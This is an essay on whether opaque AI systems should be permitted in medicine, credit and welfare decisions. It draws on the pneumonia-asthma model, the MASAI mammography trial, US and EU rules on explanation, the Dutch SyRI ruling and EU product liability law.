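Doctors have long used drugs without knowing how they work, much as a regulator might allow a driverless car on the road without an explanation of how its neural network works. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century though its mechanism remains uncertain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that these cases should guide the use of opaque AI in medicine. He thinks doctors should be able to use a system even if nobody can explain its answers, provided careful tests show that it makes a particular decision more accurately than the alternatives.

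London contrasted medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know in detail how materials behave under load. Doctors know much less about the causes of disease, and theories about which treatments should work are often wrong. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved for any use.

In some of his examples, explanations did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning. A series of trials later showed that this theory was false. Doctors also treated advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant because of a theory about how drugs act. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but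 they stopped their trial early because the people taking the supplements got lung cancer and died at higher rates.

London concluded that a general preference for simpler, less accurate models is "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some benefit that makes up for the lost accuracy. His examples support this to different degrees. Aspirin and lithium show that a treatment can help people even when nobody can explain how it works. The mastectomy case shows that a plausible explanation cannot replace a trial, but a correct explanation might still have been useful alongside one.

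Trials of lithium show that it causes patients' moods to stabilise, whatever the mechanism. A neural network that predicts illness, however, has learned which things occur together in its data, and these may not be causes. London mentions a model that linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital. This link might improve the prediction, but it doesn't show a doctor how to keep the patient well. London therefore wanted to restrict each system to the specific decisions it has been tested for.

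### How far the comparison with drugs goes

London's proposed safeguards resemble those for drugs. Developers would state what a system is for, as a drug's label states which conditions it treats. They would test it on data from varied settings and look for circumstances in which it becomes inaccurate. Before hospitals adopted it, researchers would compare it with ordinary care in a trial that measured outcomes patients care about. Someone would keep auditing it after adoption.

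The comparison with drugs works best for trials, because researchers can assign patients at random to care with or without the software. Dosage is harder to match. A doctor can start a patient on a small amount of a drug and stop if something goes wrong, but there is no equivalent way to limit the harm from a missed tumour. A hospital can instead restrict what the software decides. It might first use the software to sort the queue of scans, and only later to determine which scans get less attention.

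Drugs are also more stable than medical AI software. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule every year, whereas a company may update its software several times after a trial. Even unchanged software can become less accurate if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different population. Drugs share part of this problem, since the patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial, as London points out.

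Harm from medical software can be harder to notice than harm from a drug. A patient who develops a rash after taking a new drug may suspect the drug, but a woman whose cancer is found a year after a clear scan may never learn that software helped to clear it. Software is easier to retest, however, because a hospital can keep the scan and run the software on it again, or try a new version on thousands of old scans. Nobody can repeat a patient's treatment in that way. The comparison with drugs therefore reasonably supports permitting one version of a system, used for a stated purpose by people who will find out how its patients fared. It gives much less support to permitting a system that changes after approval or that doctors use for whatever seems convenient.

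### Reliable without being transparent

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a similar position, computational reliabilism, as a claim about knowledge. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing a system's result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. The doctor need not be able to follow the calculation, but she needs grounds for thinking the system is reliable.

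Durán and Jongsma name four kinds of grounds, taken from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can verify and validate the system by comparing its output with known solutions and experimental data. They can analyse its robustness to learn whether a result reflects something real or only a quirk of the model. The other two grounds are the record of similar systems' successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. These grounds may not carry over from one hospital to another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

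They are less clear about how much transparency matters. They say their approach does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. The rest of their argument better fits the more modest reading, on which information about a system's inner workings is one more kind of evidence and the other kinds can sometimes be enough.

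Durán and Jongsma also argue that a reliable result does not settle what a doctor should do. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups are putting safety first, and a more accurate algorithm would not show which is right. Durán and Jongsma therefore want systems to rank several suitable treatments, so that a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering than about living longer can choose accordingly.

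They do not think that opacity frees doctors from responsibility. Doctors are responsible for the mistakes they make with MRI scanners, even though they don't fully understand how the scanners work. This argument is persuasive if the doctor knows roughly when the machine goes wrong, but less so if its errors follow a pattern that nobody has noticed.

In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They mention the common fear that opacity makes bias harder to detect. The standard example of a hidden fault in medical AI comes from a 1990s pneumonia study.

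### The model that rated asthma patients as low risk

Researchers in that study wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. This was partly to save money and partly because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes what happened and applies newer methods to the same problem.

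The most accurate models were neural networks. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.77.

The researchers were also testing a less accurate system that produced rules people could read. One of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors would find this alarming, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population.

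A hospital that followed the rule might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive. The researchers found the rule in the readable system and inferred that the neural network must have learned the same thing from the same data, though people sometimes tell the story as if the researchers had found it inside the network.

Accuracy figures could not reveal the fault, because the patients used for testing had received the same kind of care as those used for training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die when they get intensive care and 20% would die without it. A model that gives them a 5% risk is right about the patients in the test data, but it becomes wrong when a hospital uses the prediction to decide who gets intensive care. Correcting the model to predict the 20% risk would lower its accuracy on the test data. The model would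 also pass the first of Durán and Jongsma's checks, which compares output with data, unless an expert asked how those patients had been treated.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural network, such as retraining it without asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got unusually aggressive care, the network might recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could see the number attached to asthma and change it.

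London argued that the model in this case was correct about which patients die under current practice, and that the mistake was using it to answer a different question. If the data had included the treatment each patient received, even a simple system would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. Caruana partly agrees. His slides, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), describe the model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

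London is right that the fault was a mismatch between the data and the decision, but people noticed it because they could read a rule. The kind of trial London recommends might have revealed the mismatch too, but only after some asthma patients had been sent home and died. The trial might also have missed it, because if the model improved care for most patients, the average result could have been good while a small group did worse.

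### Readable models and explanations after the fact

Caruana and colleagues tried to build a model that was as accurate as a neural network but still readable. They used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 facts about each, such as age, temperature and blood test results. Their model has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where p is the patient's probability of dying. The constant β₀ sets the average risk, each fⱼ gives the contribution of one fact, and each fᵢⱼ gives the contribution of a pair of facts, such as age and cancer together. A doctor can look at every contribution on a graph. Adding one point to the total multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7.

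This readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. That made it roughly as good as the old neural network, which had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data. It contained the asthma pattern again, but the researchers could remove it by setting asthma's contribution to zero. The graphs also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason. Nobody had recognised those patterns in the original study, although it had included readable models. A readable model helps only if someone looks in the right place and knows enough medicine to suspect that a pattern is misleading.

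The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further than Caruana and colleagues. She argues that people should never use opaque models for high-stakes decisions and should use interpretable ones instead. The pneumonia results support her, since the readable model was almost as accurate as the opaque ones. They offer less support in the case of mammograms, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and a radiologist would learn nothing from a graph of its contribution. A model's size can also make it hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues built another model to predict which patients would soon return to hospital. It used nearly 4,000 facts about each patient and had more than 4,400 terms, so they explained its predictions for three patients instead of going through the whole model.

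Many developers keep the opaque model and add a second program to explain it. According to the trade publication HealthExec, the legal scholars Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen and their co-authors call such systems explainable and distinguish them from interpretable ones, which make their decisions with a function that people can read. In an explainable system, the opaque model still makes the decisions, and the second program finds a readable function whose outputs closely match the model's.

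An explanation of the second kind can mislead, because two functions can give the same answers based on different factors. If asthma patients in the pneumonia data had tended to be young, a second program might have attributed their low scores to youth. That would have reassured a doctor and kept the asthma rule hidden. Durán and Jongsma add that the second program needs justifying too. The doctor has no more reason to trust a chart it produces than to trust the original model.

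This is a good objection to explanations produced after the fact, but it doesn't count against Rudin, who shares it. In a model like that of Caruana and colleagues, the graphs are the model, so they cannot misrepresent it. Durán and Jongsma also suggest that insisting on interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI. That depends on how much accuracy is lost, and in the pneumonia case the loss was very small.

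*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand how a system tends to behave, improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI, and help doctors justify their decisions. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) respond to the charge of lethal prejudice by arguing that the benefits of AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its output. If they are right, the relevant figure is the accuracy of doctors using the system, which may be quite different from the system's accuracy alone and can be measured only in a trial that includes doctors.

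### A trial with 106,000 women

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested breast screening in this way and provides perhaps the strongest outcome evidence for an opaque medical system. When its final results came out in January 2026, no other randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening had reported any, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

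In ordinary European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a procedure in which software called Transpara determined how many radiologists read each one. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to one procedure or the other between April 2021 and December 2022.

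Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start but had to finish their own reading before switching on the marks.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
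| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

In the group with AI support, radiologists detected 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) and did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause trouble. Most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. AI support did not increase detection of the least aggressive kind of cancer confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to lead to unnecessary treatment.

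The trial's main measure was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due, or within two years. These tend to be more aggressive, and screening missed many of them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 12% fewer interval cancers with AI support. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

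The researchers set out to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and the result narrowly met that standard. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the women in the trial, but the result doesn't establish that other screening programmes would miss fewer cancers.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, a statistically significant difference. But although AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the additional cancers would probably have turned up at the next screening, and finding them earlier may have made them easier to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms. The trial measured cancers, not deaths, so it can't show whether more women survived.

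The trial's results apply to radiologists and software working together. At least one radiologist read every examination, and radiologists made every decision to recall a woman for further tests. Their instructions were to recall women in the highest 1% of risk scores unless the software was obviously wrong, but they recalled only 38.9% of these women. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 recalls, presumably including many women without cancer. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Gommers said that the trial does not support replacing radiologists.

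Still, about 92% of the women in the AI group had their mammograms read by one radiologist instead of two because of a score that nobody could fully explain. If the network tended to miss some kind of tumour, that radiologist was the only remaining safeguard. Standard reading found 40 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, while AI-supported reading found 31. The difference may be due to chance, but a good overall result can hide this kind of weakness.

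Breast screening decisions are unusually easy to check against outcomes. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious area is cancer, and the cancer registry reveals most of what screening missed. Together they provide the clear record of correct and incorrect decisions that Moor required before accepting a good record in place of reasons. A radiologist can also check the software's marks against the image without knowing why it made them. Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one company's software, with one make of mammography machine, in one country's screening programme. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun using AI in screening, according to Lund University. Those that use a later version or another company's product are relying partly on evidence about different software.

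### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medical software. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its training data, test it on separate data, report how well it works for different groups of patients, and tell users about its limitations. It also recommends that they plan how to monitor performance after the device goes on sale. It does not ask them to explain how a neural network reaches each result.

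American law exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA's January 2026 guidance on such software keeps this condition. An opaque program can still reach the market, but its maker generally has to satisfy the FDA first. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for the exemption, even if doctors can review the basis for its results.

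The FDA also allows for software being less stable than a drug. Under guidance it reissued in August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a plan that describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they might bring. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

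European law requires somewhat more. According to joint guidance from the EU's medical device and AI authorities in June 2025, the AI Act treats an AI device as high-risk if an independent body must assess it under the medical device rules. The manufacturer must then design it to record events automatically, allow human oversight, and be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. This does not amount to requiring manufacturers to trace how the device produces its output, since a radiologist may be able to interpret a risk score if she knows how often women with that score have cancer. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that most of these duties should no longer apply directly to medical devices, and by late 2026 the duties had not begun to apply to them.

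The pneumonia model's predictions for asthma patients were accurate under the care they were getting, so reporting accuracy for each group of patients would not have exposed the model's fault. A reviewer would have been more likely to find the fault by asking what the hospital planned to do with patients the model rated as low risk.

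## Credit and welfare decisions that must come with reasons

Doctors can eventually check a breast scan against a biopsy or a cancer registry, but a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, and an employer never sees how a rejected candidate would have done the job. Suppose a bank lends to 800 of 1,000 applicants and 760 of them repay. It knows that 95% of its approvals were sound, but not how many of the 200 people it turned away would have repaid.

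Evidence about outcomes is therefore weakest for the people a refusal harms. Some philosophers and lawmakers also think the bank owes those people its reasons, no matter how accurate its system is. If they are right, better evidence would not remove the objection.

### What a right to explanation protects

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, begins with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero is arrested and executed without learning the charge. Her first real example comes from Washington, D.C., which introduced a model called IMPACT in 2009 to rate teachers and help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher there, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain.

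Vredenburgh argues that unexplained decisions threaten people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to influence the rules they live under, plan so that they meet those rules, and challenge mistakes. A woman who doesn't know why a bank refused her a loan can't tell whether to pay off a credit card, correct an error in her file or complain to a regulator.

This interest matters most in institutions that give some people authority over others and that nobody can reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and the job market. Vredenburgh follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish a right, she has to show that the limit protects an important interest, does so better than the alternatives, and imposes only tolerable burdens.

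One alternative to explaining decisions is to give people evidence of unfair treatment, but they may not recognise it as grounds for complaint. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several service jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. With only that score as evidence, his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Vredenburgh thinks most people in Behm's position would not have known that they had grounds to complain. Similarly, an applicant who learns that she was rejected for a job because of her credit score can't easily object unless she also knows that the employer treated the score as a sign of trustworthiness.

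Vredenburgh asks decision-makers only to state the general rules they apply, give the reasons for those rules, and tell people what usually leads to a good result. They need not reconstruct how they reached a particular decision. Her example is an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. If a fruit picker earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, the program would treat her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. It might then demand that she repay benefits she was entitled to in the fortnights when she had no income. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could spot this mistake without any record of how the program had handled their own case.

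Vredenburgh also proposes providing free experts to help people use explanations. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people received notices that said only "failure to cooperate". Previously they could have called a caseworker and learned that they had forgotten to sign a form.

The right to explanation that Vredenburgh defends does not generally require anyone to trace the mechanism behind a decision. Neural networks still pose a problem for it, because their rules may be impossible to state accurately. Her answer depends on the stakes. When a system imposes serious harms or withholds things people are entitled to, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to satisfy the rules. When it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more abstract explanation may be enough.

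She counts credit among the entitlements, although a bank might reply that nobody is entitled to its money. Her argument is stronger where poorer people need loans to get an education, and weaker where lenders use many different criteria, so that a refusal from one matters less.

*No right to an explanation*, however, argues that in most cases people have no right to an explanation of an algorithmic decision, including decisions bureaucracies make about particular people. Even if that is correct, a legislature could require reasons because they help expose errors and discrimination.

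### What the missing reason does to Herbert and April

In the example described earlier, which Kozlovski takes from Baum and colleagues, a manager called Herbert rejects a job applicant, April, on the advice of a system. April is a Black woman, and the system is biased against Black women. Herbert reasonably believes that the system is fair because an accreditation body has approved it.

If Herbert had turned April down out of his own prejudice, he would have been responsible in three senses. He would have deserved blame, he could have been asked to justify himself, and the decision would have revealed something about his values. Kozlovski argues that Herbert is not responsible in any of these senses when he relies on the system. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her, and he is effectively just passing on the system's decision.

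In a fuller version of the story, Herbert has read the applications and put April in his top three, but the system leaves her out. He has good reasons for choosing her, including her grades, experience and knowledge of a foreign language, though none is decisive. The system may have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs, or it may be biased. Its advice is only useful when it differs from what Herbert would have done anyway. But when it does differ, he can't tell which explanation is right, so his choice seems arbitrary whether he follows the advice or ignores it.

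"Arbitrary" is probably too strong. If the system had usually been right when it and Herbert disagreed, he could reasonably defer to it without knowing its reasons. But rejected candidates never do the job, so his company would struggle to find out how often the system had been right in those cases.

An explanation might expose the bias even if the system had no data on race. Suppose the explanation listed April's university, her hobbies and her postcode as the main points against her. Herbert might realise that the university was a historically Black college and that the postcode covered a mostly Black neighbourhood. He would at least have grounds to compare her with similar candidates from other universities and neighbourhoods.

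April can't tell whether she lost to a better candidate or to prejudice, so she doesn't know whether to complain or whether to change anything before she applies for another job. If she complains, Herbert can truthfully say that he knew of no bias. She might still have a claim against the company that bought the system or the developer that built it, but she would need some reason to suspect them.

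### American lenders must name their reasons

Since the 1970s, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a lender that denies credit, closes an account or worsens its terms to give the customer specific reasons in writing or tell her how to get them. Congress hoped this would discourage discrimination, help people improve their credit and let them correct mistakes. The last two aims closely match Vredenburgh's concern with people's ability to plan and to challenge decisions.

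Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender must tell an applicant the main factors it actually counted against her, not just that her score was too low. If one was the age of her car, the lender must say so, even if she can't see how that relates to repaying a loan. But it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt her application. She therefore doesn't learn whether the factor should have counted against her, and gets less than Vredenburgh thinks she is owed.

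For a traditional scorecard, the main factors are easy to find. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average and look for the largest shortfalls. If she scored 20 points below average for income, 15 below for payment history and 5 below for the age of her car, the main reason was her income, followed by her payment history.

A neural network may not add factors up in this way. Suppose that neither renting a home nor having a short credit history lowers an applicant's score by itself, but the two together lower it by 40 points. If the lender starts from her application and changes one fact at a time, each fact seems to account for all 40 points. If it starts from a typical applicant who owns a home and has a long history, and changes one fact at a time, neither seems to matter. Both calculations describe the network correctly, but they point to different reasons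 for the refusal. With hundreds of interacting factors, a lender may be unable to say confidently which were the main reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, wrote in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. Lenders could use a second program to explain the model afterwards, but they had to check that the explanations were accurate, which the agency warned might be impossible for some models. The following year, the CFPB added that lenders could not rely on reasons from its sample checklist unless those were the real reasons.

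This requirement comes closer than the rules for cars or medical devices to the first premise of the case against permission, because it makes the use of a system depend on someone's ability to explain it. It is also aimed at opacity, since the agency was concerned about models whose reasoning might be unknown even to their developers, as the law firm Orrick (2022) reported. A lender using such a model has no explanation to disclose, so a rule against secrecy would not help the applicant.

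On 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew the 2022 circular, along with dozens of other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). It said it now issued guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its enforcement. It described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final", but the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* still listed the circular in June 2026.

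The agency did not say that the circular had misread the law. In its notice, it criticised an opinion about bank fees by name but made no such criticism of the guidance on algorithms. The National Consumer Law Center's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) therefore goes slightly too far in saying that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents.

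The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, whatever technology they use. An applicant can sue a lender that doesn't. But the federal agency best placed to examine lenders' models has stopped telling lenders that using a model whose decisions can't be explained is unlawful, and it has said it will do less to enforce the law.

### What nobody could check about SyRI

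The Dutch government used a system called System Risk Indication (SyRI) to look for welfare, tax and labour fraud. Public bodies could combine up to seventeen categories of data about the residents of an area, including their jobs, debts, benefits, education and health insurance. The system compared the data with a risk model and picked out people for officials to investigate. Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers challenged the legislation behind it.

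On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology to pursue it. But they found that the legislation did not make the system transparent or verifiable enough to justify such a large intrusion.

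The government had refused to publish SyRI's risk model or its indicators because it said people would change their behaviour to avoid detection. Nobody outside the government could therefore check which facts raised a person's risk, how the model combined them, or whether it needed all the data it used. SyRI had been used only in what officials called problem districts, and the judges could not check whether the government had done enough to prevent bias against people who were poor or from immigrant families. The government also did not have to tell each person the system had flagged, so they could hardly defend themselves.

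The government told the court that SyRI was a simple decision tree that did not learn from data. If so, its officials could have followed every step, and the only problem was secrecy. The judges could not check this claim, so they could not establish whether the system was also opaque. The secrecy was enough for them to strike down the legislation, and the government did not appeal.

If the model really was a decision tree, publishing it would have answered much of the court's objection. Publishing a neural network would have helped much less, because a claimant given several million weights would still not know why the system had flagged her. The ruling therefore gives little guidance to a government that is willing to disclose everything but can't explain its system.

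### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* describes a dispute among lawyers over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

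An Austrian phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. She asked how the agency had reached this result. The agency gave her some information but argued that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court found the answer inadequate, and when the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce that finding, she went back to court.

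The EU judges held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result.

Under the ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Member states may not make a general rule that trade secrets can always be withheld. This procedure would have suited the SyRI case well, since a judge could have inspected the risk model without revealing it to fraudsters.

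The rest of the ruling also matters for opaque models, because an agency doesn't need to understand how a model works to find out how different data would have changed a score. It can alter the data and run the model again. The agency could truthfully tell the applicant who rents and has a short credit history that changing either fact would restore the 40 points, without having to decide which was the main reason. A record of the inputs, of the kind the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, would let the agency rerun the model accurately.

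An answer of this kind shows how the customer could have got a different result, but not whether the agency had a good reason to consider the facts in question. It is also unclear whether an agency that knows only how its model responds to altered data can describe the "principles" it applied. The judges did not have to decide this, because Dun & Bradstreet claimed that its method was confidential, not that the company was unable to explain it.

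The right covers only decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. But the same court had earlier held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Herbert's company might therefore owe April an explanation if its managers nearly always follow the system's advice, even though Herbert makes the final choice.

### Whether people are any easier to explain

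Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect that critics hold machines to a double standard. People who demand to see the inner workings of an algorithm rarely ask to see those of a loan officer's brain, and they would learn little if they could. People justify their decisions by citing beliefs and aims, not by describing their brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues argue that explanations of an algorithm's decisions should be of the same general kind, and that some proposed rules ask for more.

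Even the reasons people give for their own decisions can be wrong. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair on the far right but said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had influenced them. Similarly, a loan officer who refuses an applicant because of her accent might sincerely give her income as the reason.

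Models can be questioned as well as people, so questioning gives human decision-makers only part of the advantage often claimed for them. A regulator could submit the same application to a model 10,000 times with small changes, and neither fatigue nor a wish to impress would affect the answers. But a loan officer can consider a reason that the form has no box for. If an applicant says that she missed three payments because she was in hospital, the officer can understand why that matters and change his mind. The people in Indiana who received "failure to cooperate" notices no longer had someone who could do this.

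People also judge differently from one another, so one lender may accept an applicant whom another refuses. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they all rely on one company's score, all three will refuse 100 in 1,000. Something similar happened to Behm when one employer after another rejected him following a personality test. The advantage of human judgement is smaller than this calculation suggests, because loan officers often share the same prejudices, and it disappears if lenders use models that really differ.

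The last reply is that people can be held to account. An employer can dismiss a loan officer who discriminates, and that threat gives the officer a reason to be careful. Nobody can usefully threaten a model, but the law can still hold the lender responsible for whatever its model does, as American credit law does. That helps an applicant only if she can find out that she has been wronged, and one purpose of requiring reasons is to help her do so.

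Vredenburgh largely avoids the charge of a double standard because she makes the same demand of human bureaucracies, which she thinks can be just as opaque as algorithms. She also agrees with Zerilli and colleagues that people seldom need an explanation of a system's inner workings. The charge is more damaging to anyone who would ban a model merely because its mechanism can't be traced, yet leave the same decision to people whose mechanisms can't be traced either.

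American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a loan officer or a neural network made the decision, but the rule may be stricter for the network in practice. An officer can always write down a plausible reason, and it is hard to prove that the real reason was different. A lender's explanation of its model is easier to check, because an examiner can change the fact that supposedly led to the refusal and see whether the model still rejects the application.

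## European liability law: compensation when the cause cannot be proved

Someone who is refused a loan may be content with honest reasons and a chance to apply again. The warehouse worker with the broken ankle would like to know why the robot hit her, but she needs money for treatment and lost wages whether or not anyone finds out. To get compensation from a court, she usually has to prove more than that the robot hit her.

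*Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) describes three legal routes to compensation. In a fault-based claim, the injured person must prove that somebody caused the injury negligently or on purpose. In a product liability claim, they don't have to prove carelessness, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Strict liability in the fullest sense requires the least proof. Someone who uses a dangerous thing for their own purposes must pay if the danger materialises, so the injured person only has to prove that it did. European law applies the defect rule to most products, and a defect in an opaque neural network can be very hard to prove.

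### A stroller in front of a banner

Fernández Llorca and colleagues worked through several imaginary accidents to see where a claim would fail. In one, a fleet of robots cleans a pedestrian area while an employee supervises them from a control room. Someone looking in a shop window has parked a colourful baby stroller in front of an advertising banner with a similar pattern. A robot drives into the stroller, damaging it and slightly injuring the baby.

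The vision software may have mistaken the stroller for part of the banner. Or vandals may have put stickers on the banner to confuse the software, or an attacker may have jammed the sensors or taken over the robot's controls. Even if the software was at fault, several parties could be to blame. The supplier may have recently updated it because the robots kept stopping for obstacles that weren't there. To use invented numbers, the old version might have stopped the robot when it was at least 40% confident of an obstacle, while the new version required 60%. A stroller detected with 50% confidence would then have stopped the robot before the update but not after it. Or the supplier may have been slow to release a correction, the city slow to install it, or the supervisor inattentive.

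Suppose everyone cooperates, and the family's expert gets the robot's logs and technical documents. She finds that the robot's list of detected objects does not include the stroller. The raw sensor data look normal, so she can rule out jamming. She can reasonably suppose that the robot kept going because it had not detected the stroller, but she may be unable to establish why it failed to detect it. She also cannot rule out that the stroller's brake was off and the stroller rolled into the robot's path. The manufacturer might then show that the same robot stops for the same stroller in slightly different light.

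She would have even less evidence if a single network turned the sensor readings directly into motor commands, a possibility that Fernández Llorca and colleagues raise for a delivery drone that hits a child while landing. There might be no list of detected objects to check and no intermediate step that a person could read.

They chose these examples to be difficult. They left out accidents that compulsory insurance would cover, such as those involving driverless cars, and assumed that the victim sues the companies that supplied the AI. The examples therefore show how a deserving claim could fail but don't measure how often that would happen. Still, the expert's problem is realistic, and her fee would be far more than the price of a new stroller.

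### Easing the burden of proof

The European Union is making compensation claims easier to win when the cause of harm cannot be proved, without banning the products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products and explicitly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The old law still covers products sold earlier, so many injured people will have to rely on it for years.

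A claimant must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. But once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them. It can also order the defendant to present technical evidence in an easily understood form.

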